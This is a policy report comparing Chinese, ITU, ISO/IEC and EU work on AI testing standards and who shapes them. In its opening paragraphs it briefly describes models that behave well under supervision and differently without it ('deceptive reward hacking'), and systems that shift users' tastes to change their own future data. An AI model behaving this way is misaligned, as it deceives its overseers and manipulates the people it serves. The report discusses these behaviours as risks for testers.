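The outline goes further on loss of control than NIST's list does. It names "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model earns higher rewards by learning to act one way under supervision and another way without it. It also describes models that change the data they will later receive. A recommendation system could do this by gradually altering its users' tastes. Western researchers have worried about both problems for years, and this Alibaba-led project includes them.

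Oddly, the outline doesn't apply this concern to testing. Its table of risk sources lists testing data and the way tests are run, but says these risks are the same as in conventional AI. A model that acts differently under supervision could behave well in a test and badly afterwards. Unless the final text changes this, it will name the problem without giving testers any advice on handling it.

The line on values comes under accuracy and requires generated content to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". This wording is close to that of Chinese regulation. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require companies to uphold mainstream values, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require content to reflect "core socialist values". NIST's profile includes no corresponding risk.

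The phrase may also be a clumsy translation of something harmless. Most developers want their models to respect the law and ordinary social norms, and the outline's section on fairness calls for content that suits "various preferences in society", which suggests pluralism. The larger problem for testers is that the phrase doesn't specify whose values to use. A Chinese and an American laboratory could grade the same answer on Taiwan in opposite ways and both claim to follow the guidance.

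Companies may have shaped the outline as much as governments did. The outline describes malicious users as hard to manage at the model level and makes the businesses that offer the model as a platform, service or product responsible for managing them. That division of responsibility would suit Alibaba, which publishes model weights for anyone to download, and would suit Western developers of downloadable models equally well. But Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, which would take on some of the duties.

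Much of the rest was still blank, including the clauses on analysing risks, treating them and choosing controls, which had only headings. The outline therefore shows what the first drafters intended, but the working group wrote most of the practical guidance later.

### What would count as evidence

To show that politics shaped the text, researchers would need to know who asked for each change and why. SC 42 keeps that information. Comments on a committee draft carry the name of the national body that made them, and the project's experts record how they dealt with each one.

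If five national bodies asked the group to delete the line on social values because nobody can measure it, and the project leader kept it without giving a technical reason, that would be strong evidence of Chinese influence. If the group replaced the line with "applicable law" at the request of Western members, that would show that Western members had shaped the text too. If the Chinese experts deleted the line themselves, the translation theory would be more plausible. A vote that split along political lines would be weaker evidence, because countries with similar politics often have similar commercial interests.

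Almost all of these records are confidential, because ISO restricts SC 42's working documents to people with an account. Outsiders can read the proposal forms and the outline of TS 25568 because the Bureau of Indian Standards put them on its website. A technical specification also skips the enquiry stage, when some national bodies invite public comments. SC 42 is writing its series on testing as technical specifications too, so choosing this route is not especially Chinese.

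The eight objectives, including the line on values, are identical in the June 2024 outline and the version that members received with the October ballot. Working Group 3 and the secretariat both had time to question that line, and the members then approved the project. This is only weak evidence that nobody minded, because members were voting on whether to start the work and may have left the wording for later.

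### Influence or commitment

China's plans for SC 42 give some support to the view that leadership is a way to gain influence. In 2018, DigiChina wrote that the Chinese government wanted a "right to speak" in international bodies. It warned that Chinese success in AI standards might favour technical organisations close to governments and weaken independent civil society groups. In July 2025, the aims of China's mirror committee included turning Chinese standards into international ones, submitting more proposals and taking leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data.

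One of those aims is for other countries to adopt the mirror committee's AI benchmarks, including frameworks for evaluating artificial general intelligence. A benchmark would export political judgements much more effectively than guidance on risk, because it comes with questions and a scoring rule. Adoption is still only an aim, since none of the eleven documents that SESEC lists is such a benchmark.

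The same plans also support the more hopeful view that leading a project commits a country to common rules. The mirror committee's working group for international standards put faster adoption of suitable international standards first on its list, along with better compatibility between Chinese and international texts. A country that leads a project also has to answer other members' objections, and would find it awkward to reject the result afterwards.

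But China could make its standards compatible either by changing its own rules to match the international text or by writing the international text to match its own rules. Sun Wei, an official at SAMR, told the November briefing that China keeps its domestic and international standards compatible, and in the same remarks offered the world mature "Chinese standards solutions", 王 reports. China may do neither for TS 25568, since the Alibaba Cloud experts behind a Chinese version expect that version to differ substantially from the international text.

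European Union bodies may already be using a Chinese-led standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality. Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, said they had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI systems comply with rules. 付, who reports the remark, doesn't name the bodies. If Fan is right, the adoption counts as Chinese influence, but it also suggests that European officials found nothing unacceptable in the text.

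The published version of TS 25568 will be a better test of Chinese influence than either government's statements. Anyone who buys a copy will be able to see whether "mainstream social values" stayed in the text after the other 48 members commented, and whether the group added useful content under the empty headings.

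## What the ITU has produced on AI testing

The ITU has already approved Recommendations on testing large AI models, AI agents and programs that write code. SC 42 has moved most slowly on these subjects and is still drafting its specification on testing generative text systems. The ITU's Recommendations are free to download, while ISO sells its standards. But there is little sign that Western testers helped write the Recommendations or use them.

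Most of SC 42's testing documents cover how to plan and report tests of almost any AI system, while the ITU's usually cover one type of product, listing what it should be able to do and how to check. A company choosing between two customer-service programs would probably find such a list more useful than general advice on risk.

The ITU's testing texts mostly belong to its F.748 series, which is part of its standards for multimedia services. AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* shows how specialised the series is, with separate texts on data annotation and on systems that detect what a driver is doing. These are the main ones on large models and generative AI:

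| Recommendation | Approved | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| F.748.44 | March 2025 | A benchmark for foundation models |
| F.748.45 | March 2025 | AI that writes code for multimedia applications |
| F.748.46 | March 2025 | AI agents built on large pre-trained models |
| F.748.56 | October 2025 | AI-generated content |
| F.748.57 | October 2025 | Multimedia applications that use generative AI |
| F.748.77 | December 2025 | A general framework for assessing foundation models |

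The broader texts in the table also contain material on testing. ITU's *Artificial intelligence generated content* (2025) summarises F.748.56, which describes the layers of a system that generates content, from chips to applications, and sets out test scenarios, metrics and workflows.

In a paper for a UN commission, ITU (2025) counted more than 470 AI standards that it had published or was developing. SC 42 had 101 at about the same time. The totals aren't comparable, because the ITU's includes standards for using AI to manage telephone networks, run smart cities and measure greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the ITU's standards have nothing to do with testing a model.

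### How F.748.77 assesses a model

ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the official record for F.748.77, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition covers the models behind chatbots and those that work with images or sound.

The tester starts by deciding what the assessment needs to find out, then prepares a test environment and datasets, runs the tests and analyses the results. Publishing them is optional. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, an article from a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, lists six criteria:

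- functionality
- accuracy
- reliability
- security
- interactivity
- applicability in the real world

Together, these should show how well a model performs on different tasks, how it handles errors and hostile inputs, and whether it can operate safely. Under F.748.77, testing tools should also give consistent results, disclose their metrics and not favour a particular model or technology. Disclosing the metrics would help two laboratories work out why their scores differ, even if they never agreed on a common grader.

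The companion benchmark, F.748.44, is more specific about what to test. It covers a model's understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and provides for both automated and human evaluation. According to the summary in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the benchmark should help companies improve their models and help users choose between products. The ITU approved the benchmark nine months before the general framework, so the framework did not guide the benchmark from the start.

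Neither the ITU's summary of F.748.77 nor CADE's article mentions a passing score, a minimum number of prompts or a way to weight the six criteria. If the standard leaves the weights open, two testers could follow the same workflow with the same data and report different overall scores. For a model that scores 90 out of 100 on five criteria and 40 on security, a tester who weights all six equally would report 82, while one who gives security half the total weight would report 65.

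The two descriptions also don't mention dangerous capabilities or models that recognise when they are being tested. "Security" could include some of this, but it could equally mean little more than resistance to malicious inputs. F.748.77 emphasises whether a product works well, and it seems to have the same gaps as SC 42's documents in the areas that government testers worry about most.

### Quicker than SC 42, but not quick

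The ITU registered F.748.77 as a project on 22 August 2023, almost nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Study Group 21, the ITU's current multimedia group, took over the project when a new four-year study period began in 2025. Its members agreed on 17 October 2025 that the draft was mature, and it was approved on 14 December, according to the ITU record. The ITU published it on 11 March 2026.

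The ITU's whole process took about two and a half years. SC 42's specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, took three years and ten months. Preparing the text took most of the time in both cases. The ITU took only 58 days to approve the agreed draft, so its fast approval process explains little of the difference.

That process is closed to drafts with regulatory or policy implications, so the ITU's members evidently regarded an assessment of foundation models, including their security, as a technical matter. They might not treat a text that set limits on dangerous capabilities the same way.

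### Tests for agents

ITU's *AI Agents* describes F.748.46 as a set of requirements and rating methods for agents built on foundation models. Testers rate how well an agent perceives images, generates content in several media, remembers earlier information and plans its work. SC 42's testing documents address this subject only in general terms.

Measuring the abilities the ITU names is useful, but it mostly shows whether an agent can do its job. A safety tester would also want to know whether the agent stays within its permissions and stops when told to, and the ITU names neither of these.

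The same group has further projects on how agents exchange tasks and messages, how several agents work together, and what a platform for agents should provide. It also has a project on smartphone agents, which includes evaluation methods, and one on customer-service agents, which focuses on the system's design and its connections to other programs. Dividing the work by product suits the ITU's members, many of which build or operate communications services. It also means that the texts on agents mostly deal with connecting products and comparing their features.

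### Who writes these texts and who uses them

The public record for F.748.77 lists seven editors: Xiaojia Song, Dandan Huang, Xiaofei Dong, Yuwei Wang, Junlan Feng, Jian Sun and Di Jin. All seven names appear to be Chinese. The record doesn't give their employers, but Junlan Feng is probably the chief scientist of that name at China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator. The field for members supporting the project is blank.

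The record doesn't show how much of the text came from CAICT and how much from operators, equipment makers or others, but other evidence makes a largely Chinese origin likely. Exovera and Neaher and colleagues found that Chinese experts lead far more ITU work than American ones, and CAICT briefed Chinese companies on the ITU at the April 2026 meeting in Beijing. The facial recognition texts came about in a similar way.

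The ITU lists SC 42 as a liaison on the F.748.77 project, together with Study Group 13 and an AI standards committee of the IEEE, the engineers' association. This doesn't mean that SC 42's members agreed with the text, or even that many of them read it.

There is no public sign that a Western government tester or a leading Western AI developer uses F.748.77, F.748.46 or the related benchmark. A company could follow a Recommendation without announcing it, though, and F.748.77 has been available for less than nine months. The testing network has written its own guidance, and American developers have little commercial reason to follow a voluntary UN text that their customers don't ask for. The ITU documents can only serve as a common method if both China and the West use them.

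### The Geneva workshops of July 2025

The ITU has had more success getting Western researchers to discuss testing than to write standards. It held two workshops on testing at its AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025.

American and Dutch organisations gave the presentations at the opening session, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025). Princeton University discussed testing self-driving cars and argued that people come to trust a system when it performs reliably on unfamiliar data. Berkeley presented ways to attack language models. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, found too few openly available tools for assessing AI security and was developing a framework for the Dutch government. Atlas Computing, a research organisation, proposed building safety rules into AI chips, with a secure channel through which several governments could agree to update the rules.

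The next session covered international cooperation, including a joint exercise in which Japan and Britain checked whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. Speakers used the exercise to show that countries' different tolerance for risk can affect a shared test. They also warned that developers update models weekly, so an annual certificate is soon out of date. The ITU's account rarely attributes the session's remarks to speakers, so it doesn't show whether Chinese testers took part or what they said.

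One practical suggestion was to map the terms that ISO, NIST, the ITU, the IEEE and the OECD use into a single open glossary. Their vocabularies only partly overlap, and translating between them is slow and causes mistakes. The glossary would suit a mixed group of Chinese and Western experts because nobody would have to run a test or reveal a result.

On 9 July the participants of the second workshop split into three groups:

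| Group | Problems | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Confusing terms, unequal access to models, and large differences between countries' ability to test | Standard terms and metrics, and clear roles for those involved |
| Standards | Gaps in test environments, data and reproducibility, and in assessing misuse, cyber and biological risks | Technical reports mapping existing standards, and early work that could go through an ITU focus group |
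| Institutions | Poor sharing of information, and governance too slow for the technology | Coordination with regular feedback, and complementary roles for international organisations |

The standards group came closest to the concerns of the government institutes. It listed biological and cyber risks, which the public descriptions of the F.748 texts don't, and wanted a dialogue on security testing for frontier models. The conclusions on institutions were vaguer. They favored better coordination and less duplication, which almost anyone could support without changing what they do.

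Participants agreed to continue the dialogue. The proposed actions included regular meetings and technical reports on test environments, protocols and risk management. The ITU's account includes no budget or deadline.

### What happened a year later

On 10 July 2026, the ITU held another workshop on testing at the same summit. Its organiser, Study Group 11, works on network signalling and protocols and how to test them. *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists the workshop's three themes: benchmarking and monitoring AI so that users notice when its performance declines, using AI to run tests, and using AI to write test scripts.

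Two of the three themes were therefore about using AI as a testing tool rather than testing AI. The monitoring theme is relevant to evaluation because a model that performs well before release can get worse afterwards. But this problem concerns network operators more than government testers, and it is not closely related to the biological risks raised in 2025.

RCC names only speakers from its own region. Andrey Kucheryavy, of a telecommunications university in St Petersburg, and Anna Abramova, of the AI centre at Moscow's diplomatic university MGIMO, presented a Central Asian "sandbox" (a controlled test setting) for AI benchmarking, which their institutions are building with RCC. A shared regional facility makes sense for countries that can't afford a testing institute, but Russian involvement would make it an awkward place for Western governments to cooperate. ITU (2026) lists a document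 on the workshop's outcomes, but only members with an account can open it.

The 2025 dialogue seems to have had little direct follow-up. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), the closing statement on that year's summit, mentions neither a continuing dialogue on trustworthy testing nor any of the proposed technical reports. Members may have worked on the reports in private. Public work on the subject resumed in a narrower, more technical form.

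The closing statement announces a new Focus Group on Agentic AI, which will develop frameworks for digital identity and for keeping agents trustworthy and accountable throughout their lifecycle. *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026) attributes the urgency to the growth of automated traffic, which now makes up more than half of all internet traffic, much sooner than people expected. When an agent sends a request to a website, the website's operator may need to know who runs the agent and what it has permission to do.

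Identity also matters for testing. A test result is of little use to a bank that can't tell whether the agent on its website is the version that passed. However, the announcement doesn't say the group will write test methods, and Onoe describes the group's task in terms of identity and trust.

ITU focus groups are open to non-members, so an American laboratory could send an engineer without its company joining the ITU, and a British institute could do the same without waiting for its government to negotiate a position. But if Western experts left when a focus group's reports went to a study group, other participants would turn the experts' ideas into a standard without them.

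### Why countries disagree about the ITU's role

The ITU has 194 member states, while SC 42 had 75 participating members and observers in September 2025. Many poorer countries lack the experts to follow SC 42's work, but their communications ministries already send people to the ITU to discuss radio frequencies and network standards. These countries have a seat and a vote at the ITU, where AI is also on the agenda.

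Developing countries also want help with more than standards. Onoe writes that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, and that developing countries other than China have less than a tenth of the world's data centre capacity but half its internet users. Egypt led a resolution at an ITU development conference in 2025 calling for technical assistance and training, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. A country without a testing institute may value such assistance and training more than a seat on a working group on metrics.

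China benefits from the same arrangement. Its operators and equipment makers know the ITU well, and a Recommendation can reach governments that don't write their own AI standards. China has found partners for this work, including some that distrust it elsewhere. APT's *New Res (AI)* records a joint Asia-Pacific proposal for an ITU resolution on standards for AI safety and trustworthiness. A China Telecom employee led the proposal, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran.

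The United States generally prefers bodies that give companies and engineers more say than the ITU does. Fort's account of weak proposals and departing American firms suggests a cycle in which falling attendance by American experts makes it easier for others to set the agenda and gives the remaining Americans less reason to stay.

The United States also objects to the ITU taking on new subjects, and has asked members to focus the organisation's next strategic plan on its "core mission and goals". The secretariat, however, has been broadening the ITU's work. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* groups its AI activities under solutions, skills, and standards and policy, and refers to a request for more money to support them.

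AI is only part of a long-running argument over the ITU's powers. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) describes a dispute over whether ITU resolutions should respect the shared role of companies, engineers and civil society in running the internet, or expand the ITU's authority. People who fought the ITU over New IP, Huawei's proposed successor to the internet protocol, have reason to be wary when it takes up AI.

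Other Western governments also have reservations, though these seem milder. In comments on one paragraph of a draft ITU policy text, Britain asked to delete a reference to the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity, which China had sponsored. The United States went much further at the ITU's conference in Doha.

### The argument in Doha

The Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years, is the ITU's highest decision-making body. It met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The main AI text on its agenda was Resolution 214, which members adopted in Bucharest in 2022 and which guides the agency's AI programme.

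The United States helped create the ITU's 2022 resolution on artificial intelligence. The text combined a US-Canadian proposal with one from European governments, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID commentary by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. Four years later, the United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics.

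The new name, "super intelligence", came from President Trump. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme". ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reports that on the same day, an official in the State Department bureau that directs American missions to UN agencies told staff to use the new term in all documents and positions. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), posted on 25 October, about two weeks before the conference opened, included the amendment to Resolution 214.

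The proposed ban might have allowed some technical work, since a method for measuring a model's accuracy need not support any regulation. A test meant to help regulators decide whether a model was safe would have been harder to defend. The ban would probably have covered much of what the 2025 workshops discussed, including which institutions should coordinate testing.

China submitted a different proposal jointly with India and Viet Nam. Australia and groups of African, Arab and European states also proposed changes. Rutkowski, who opposed the American plan, calls the other five proposals modest. If so, the dispute in Doha put the United States at odds with its allies as well as with China.

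The published outcome is closer to what the others wanted. Governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) adds that members will promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and best practices that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills.

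That summary still uses the term "AI" and supports more work on standards. But it ties the standards to communications technology and doesn't mention AI ethics, AI regulation or model testing. American negotiators may have secured some limits in exchange for their agreement, or the wording may just reflect the ITU's usual business.

The resolution would show which, but the public can't read the version agreed in Doha. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal decisions. The ITU posted a provisional copy on 27 November for authorised users only. Any limit on work that supports governance or regulation would matter for testing, because it would determine whether the study groups may write tests for regulators as well as for buyers.

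## Whether Chinese and Western testers follow the agreed texts

A country that votes for a text in SC 42 does not have to use it. China can help to write a standard, approve it and then issue a different one at home, and so can any European country. China and Europe have both done this to some extent. They have adopted SC 42 documents on how a company should organise its work on AI, but each has mostly written its own texts to support laws or to serve as the national way of testing models.

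### How a text reaches a tester

National bodies can adopt an international standard as their own. In an identical adoption, they change little more than the cover, foreword and language. In a modified adoption, they make technical changes and declare them. Many national standards are not adoptions of either kind, because their drafters borrowed a definition or a diagram and wrote the rest themselves.

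Adoption puts a text in the national catalogue, but testers still need a reason to use it. Its use is voluntary unless a law refers to it, a certifier audits companies against it, or a customer asks for it in a contract.

The European Union ties standards to law in a particularly formal way. According to *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the European Commission's guide to the standards behind the EU's AI Act, the Commission first asks the European standards organisations for a "harmonised" standard. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the Act, unless they can prove otherwise.

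Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* explains that an ISO/IEC text can also gain legal weight indirectly. A listed standard may make a normative reference to another text, which means that companies cannot meet one of the listed standard's requirements without that text. Following the referenced text then counts towards compliance too. Companies may offer any other standard as evidence, but they have to show how it satisfies the law.

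The prefix of a Chinese standard's number shows its legal force. GB standards are mandatory, GB/T standards are voluntary and GB/Z documents are guidance. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025 to support a government measure that requires such labels. Nine guidance documents on AI agents are in preparation, and Chinese experts told SESEC that such documents might later become voluntary or even mandatory standards.

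AI certification mostly covers organisations. BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, as a framework that companies can seek certification against. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and kept records. Certificates from Shanghai and London would suggest that two companies manage AI in a similar way, but would not show how their models perform in tests.

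Government purchasing could be a stronger incentive. Faveri and colleagues count procurement rules among the tools governments can use to influence companies without regulating them. If a health ministry bought only chatbots tested under one specification, developers would quickly have a reason to use it. The clearest example in this field so far comes from China and involves a Chinese standard.

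### What China adopts and what it rewrites

SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025) lists two national standards on the same subjects as SC 42's basic texts: GB/T 41867-2022 on terminology and GB/T 45081-2024 on management systems. It does not record how either relates to the corresponding SC 42 text. GB/T 45081 is very probably an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. It is less clear whether GB/T 41867 follows SC 42's glossary, ISO/IEC 22989. The two came out in the same year and probably overlap, but their definitions may differ.

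China's standard for assessing an organisation's ability to manage AI risk, GB/T 46347-2025, follows the international text only in outline. Published in October 2025, it takes its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on the subject, but SESEC states that it is neither an identical nor a modified adoption. The Chinese standard has its own model, with risk levels, risk elements and required capabilities, and a quantitative method for placing an AI product at one of the levels.

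That makes the Chinese text more specific than the international one, which every organisation may adapt to its own circumstances. A Chinese assessor and a foreign one could therefore follow similar steps, but only the Chinese assessor would produce a grade, and the foreign assessor would have nothing to compare it with.

The main drafters of China's planned national standard on generative AI risk work for Alibaba Cloud and also contribute to TS 25568, the Chinese-led SC 42 project on the same subject. They used the international draft as the framework for the national one. But in December 2025, an Alibaba Cloud expert told SAC/TC28/SC42's trustworthiness group that the technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The expert expected the necessary changes to be too large even for a modified adoption.

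The drafters are helping to write the international text, so they can't have misunderstood it. They apparently want SC 42 to have one standard on generative AI risk and China to have another. Many experts in the group also urged publishing the Chinese standard before the SC 42 text was ready, to give China an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage. If that happens, Chinese delegates could enter the final SC 42 rounds with a finished national standard to defend, which would make compromise harder.

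### The national method for testing large models

GB/T 45288 is China's series of standards on large AI models. SESEC reports that the series supports China's rules on synthetic content and on generative AI services, and that CESI calls it the country's first national framework for evaluating large models. Parts 1 to 3 cover general requirements, testing, and the maturity of a provider's service. Further parts on vision, multimodal, coding and speech models are in preparation.

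The cover of SAMR's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025) gives 28 February 2025 as the date of both issue and entry into force. SESEC gives the publication date of the first three parts as 29 December 2025, which is wrong for at least part 2, though its own slides listed all three as published that September. Part 2 therefore came out eight months before ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, SC 42's general guide to testing AI, and could not have built on the finished text.

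Part 2 divides a model's abilities into understanding and generation and lists 46 typical tasks, including classifying text, solving mathematical problems, recognising a speaker's voice, answering questions about a video, translating and writing code. A text model has to pass a basic set of 12 tasks before it can go on to harder ones such as mathematics, programming and long documents. The standard sets no pass mark, however, so testers have to decide for themselves what counts as passing.

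On procedure, part 2 is more definite than much of what SC 42 has planned for generative text:

- Each ability needs at least 200 test items.
- The tester runs the test three times and averages the results.
- Automatic tests need reference answers and a defined scoring rule.
- Human raters need training and written criteria.
- If another AI model does the grading, people have to review its work.

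These are requirements, not recommendations. They include a minimum number of test items, which the proposal for TS 42119-8 left out.

A score from 200 questions is only moderately useful. A model that answers 160 of them correctly scores 80 percent, but the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 74 to 85 percent, and another model could score several points higher by luck. Running the same questions three times evens out variation in the model's answers, but the result still depends on which questions the tester chose. Part 2 does not require testers to report an interval.

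The standard also does not list what a test report must contain, so a laboratory could follow it without disclosing how often its AI grader was wrong.

An annex recommends that people score each open-ended answer from 1 to 5, overall and on eight qualities: relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, obedience to instructions, truthfulness and harmfulness. A high harmfulness score means that the model refuses harmful requests. Harmful content includes violence, discrimination, illegal material and anything contrary to China's "core socialist values". A Western laboratory could use the other seven scales unchanged, but it would have to rewrite the harmfulness scale.

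Averaging is a poor way to measure rare harms, however harmlessness is defined. Suppose a model scores 5 out of 5 for harmlessness on 196 answers and 1 on four others that give dangerous instructions. Its average is 4.92. A government worried about severe misuse would care about those four answers, but they barely lower the average. None of the 46 tasks tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, or how it behaves as an agent with access to other programs.

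Part 2 cites only Chinese standards, even though several of its formulas, including those for precision, recall and F1, also appear in the Chinese-led TS 4213, which had been out for more than two years by then. Because these formulas match, testers in Beijing and Berlin mean the same thing by "recall". But the lack of a common reference can still cause confusion. Part 2 puts the ordinary F1 formula under a heading that names "micro-F1", a version that pools all classes. A tester with several classes therefore has to guess how to combine them, and the choice can move a score by more than 20 points.

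### The part that Siemens played

Siemens was the only foreign company involved in parts 1 and 2, according to SESEC. Part 2 lists 77 organisations as drafters, with CESI first and Siemens's Chinese subsidiary 70th. The others include Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu, several universities and the state broadcaster.

Siemens's position on the list shows that it was not among the leaders, but is otherwise weak evidence of how much it contributed, because many of the later names run roughly in alphabetical order. Its presence shows that a foreign company with a Chinese subsidiary could join the drafting of China's main testing standard. An American AI developer that does not offer its models in China would have less reason to try, and would probably be less welcome.

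### Who uses the Chinese tests

*大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (2025) makes GB/T 45288.2 a normative reference. The guide is meant to help banks and other financial institutions in the Chengdu and Chongqing region compare language models and choose a suitable one. A bank that follows it will want results under the Chinese method, so a supplier that hopes to sell to the bank has a reason to provide them.

Another Chinese standard probably matters more for safety. SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, and more than half of its 22 pages are an annex on assessment methods. The standard is voluntary, but Chinese rules require many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment.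 Companies preparing for one have an incentive to use methods the authorities have already published.

### The move to a closed loop

At the December 2025 meeting of China's mirror committee, Yang Lei of CESI described a shift in China's AI industry from an "open-loop" ecosystem to a "closed-loop" one. In the past, many Chinese models relied on foreign chips and foreign models, and developers also took their testing methods from abroad. With the success of models such as DeepSeek and the growth of Chinese hardware makers, the industry was moving towards domestic suppliers for chips, models, systems, testing and evaluation.

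A country that wants its own tests has less use for a shared one, so this is discouraging for anyone who hopes SC 42 will produce common practice. But Yang was describing a direction, and the same committee's plans for 2025 included converting as many international standards as possible into national ones to fill gaps. The two aims are compatible if China imports terms and management rules but writes the tests itself, which is broadly what it has done so far.

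Later events fit the closed-loop account. In February 2026 an industry alliance whose members include CAICT and China Mobile launched AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) describes it as a safety evaluation framework that runs on the alliance's "independently developed" testing platform. The alliance also planned a national testing and validation platform for the rest of the year.

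*China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality* (Li, 2026) reports that China is also establishing national standards for measuring AI performance and building dedicated metrology centres. The framework covers 14 sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing and transport.

Metrology centres traditionally keep references, such as weights and gauges, that other laboratories use to check their instruments. An AI equivalent might be a secret set of questions or a grader with a known error rate. Laboratories could use such references to check whether they get the same score for the same model, a question that written standards leave open. The references would help foreign testers only if the centres shared them or used internationally agreed measures.

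### Which SC 42 texts Europe took over

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations that handle most subjects, work on AI through a joint committee, JTC 21. The 1991 Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN is meant to stop them from writing the same standard twice. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO and IEC as providing the technical foundation and JTC 21 as connecting it to EU law.

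JTC 21 has adopted a good deal of SC 42's work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is the European edition of the risk management guidance that China borrowed from. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) adopts a technical report on bias. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 followed in 2026, and BSI found no technical differences between it and the original.

Europe then decided that some of these texts were unsuitable for the AI Act. The clearest case is ISO/IEC 42001, whose goals and definitions, according to the European Commission, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates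 the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the Official Journal to October 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not gain legal weight through EN 18286 either, unless JTC 21 changed its approach late in the drafting. The draft of EN 18286 deliberately avoided normative references and used tables in its annexes to relate its clauses to other standards. Estonia's standards catalogue does not link the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 to any EU law. A European company can therefore be certified under the international standard and still have to prove separately that it satisfies the EU AI Act.

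JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes the decision to the special features of the European context. Fifteen months later, the Alibaba Cloud expert used much the same argument about the Chinese context to set aside international work on AI risk.

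The European argument reflects a real difference in purpose. ISO/IEC 23894 helps an organisation manage its own AI-related risks, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside it. For example, a bank's lending system could pose a small risk to the bank but a serious one to the customers it wrongly rejects.

The EU also has stronger tools for steering the European standards organisations than for steering ISO and IEC, Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux*, which compares the EU's dealings with several standards bodies. The Commission requests the European standards, helps to pay for them and decides whether to list them. Its officials have also been unusually involved in AI working groups, especially on fundamental rights. The EU depends more on persuasion in ISO and IEC.

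Writing the standards in Europe makes cooperation with China harder. SAC could vote on ISO/IEC 42001 but had no vote on EN 18286, because only European countries belong to CEN and CENELEC. When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen in November 2025, its observers came from Japan and Canada, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A European text can still influence Chinese exporters, but they will have to accept it as written.

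The European route may not be much quicker. JTC 21 had approved the proposal for EN 18286 by September 2024, so the standard took about two years. The other standards are late, and the Commission blames a shortage of technical experts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems that these standards are meant to support.

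### Where Europe still shares the drafting of tests

Europe has followed SC 42 more closely on testing than on risk. ETUC lists three projects in JTC 21's programme that ISO and IEC lead: ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language systems, ISO/IEC 24029-3 on statistical tests of neural networks' robustness, and ISO/IEC 24970 on logging. China can comment and vote on all three.

JTC 21 is writing its own standard on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281, but the standard's scope matches that of ISO/IEC 23282 almost word for word, with "computer vision" in place of "natural language processing". Even the European text therefore seems to have started from SC 42's idea of an evaluation.

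The AI Act's harmonised standards are also limited to high-risk systems, such as software for medical or hiring decisions, and do not cover the most capable models. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice. Even if Europe adopted every SC 42 testing standard unchanged, the main EU document on testing these models would still be this code, which China had no part in drafting through SC 42.

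### The Chinese claim about data quality

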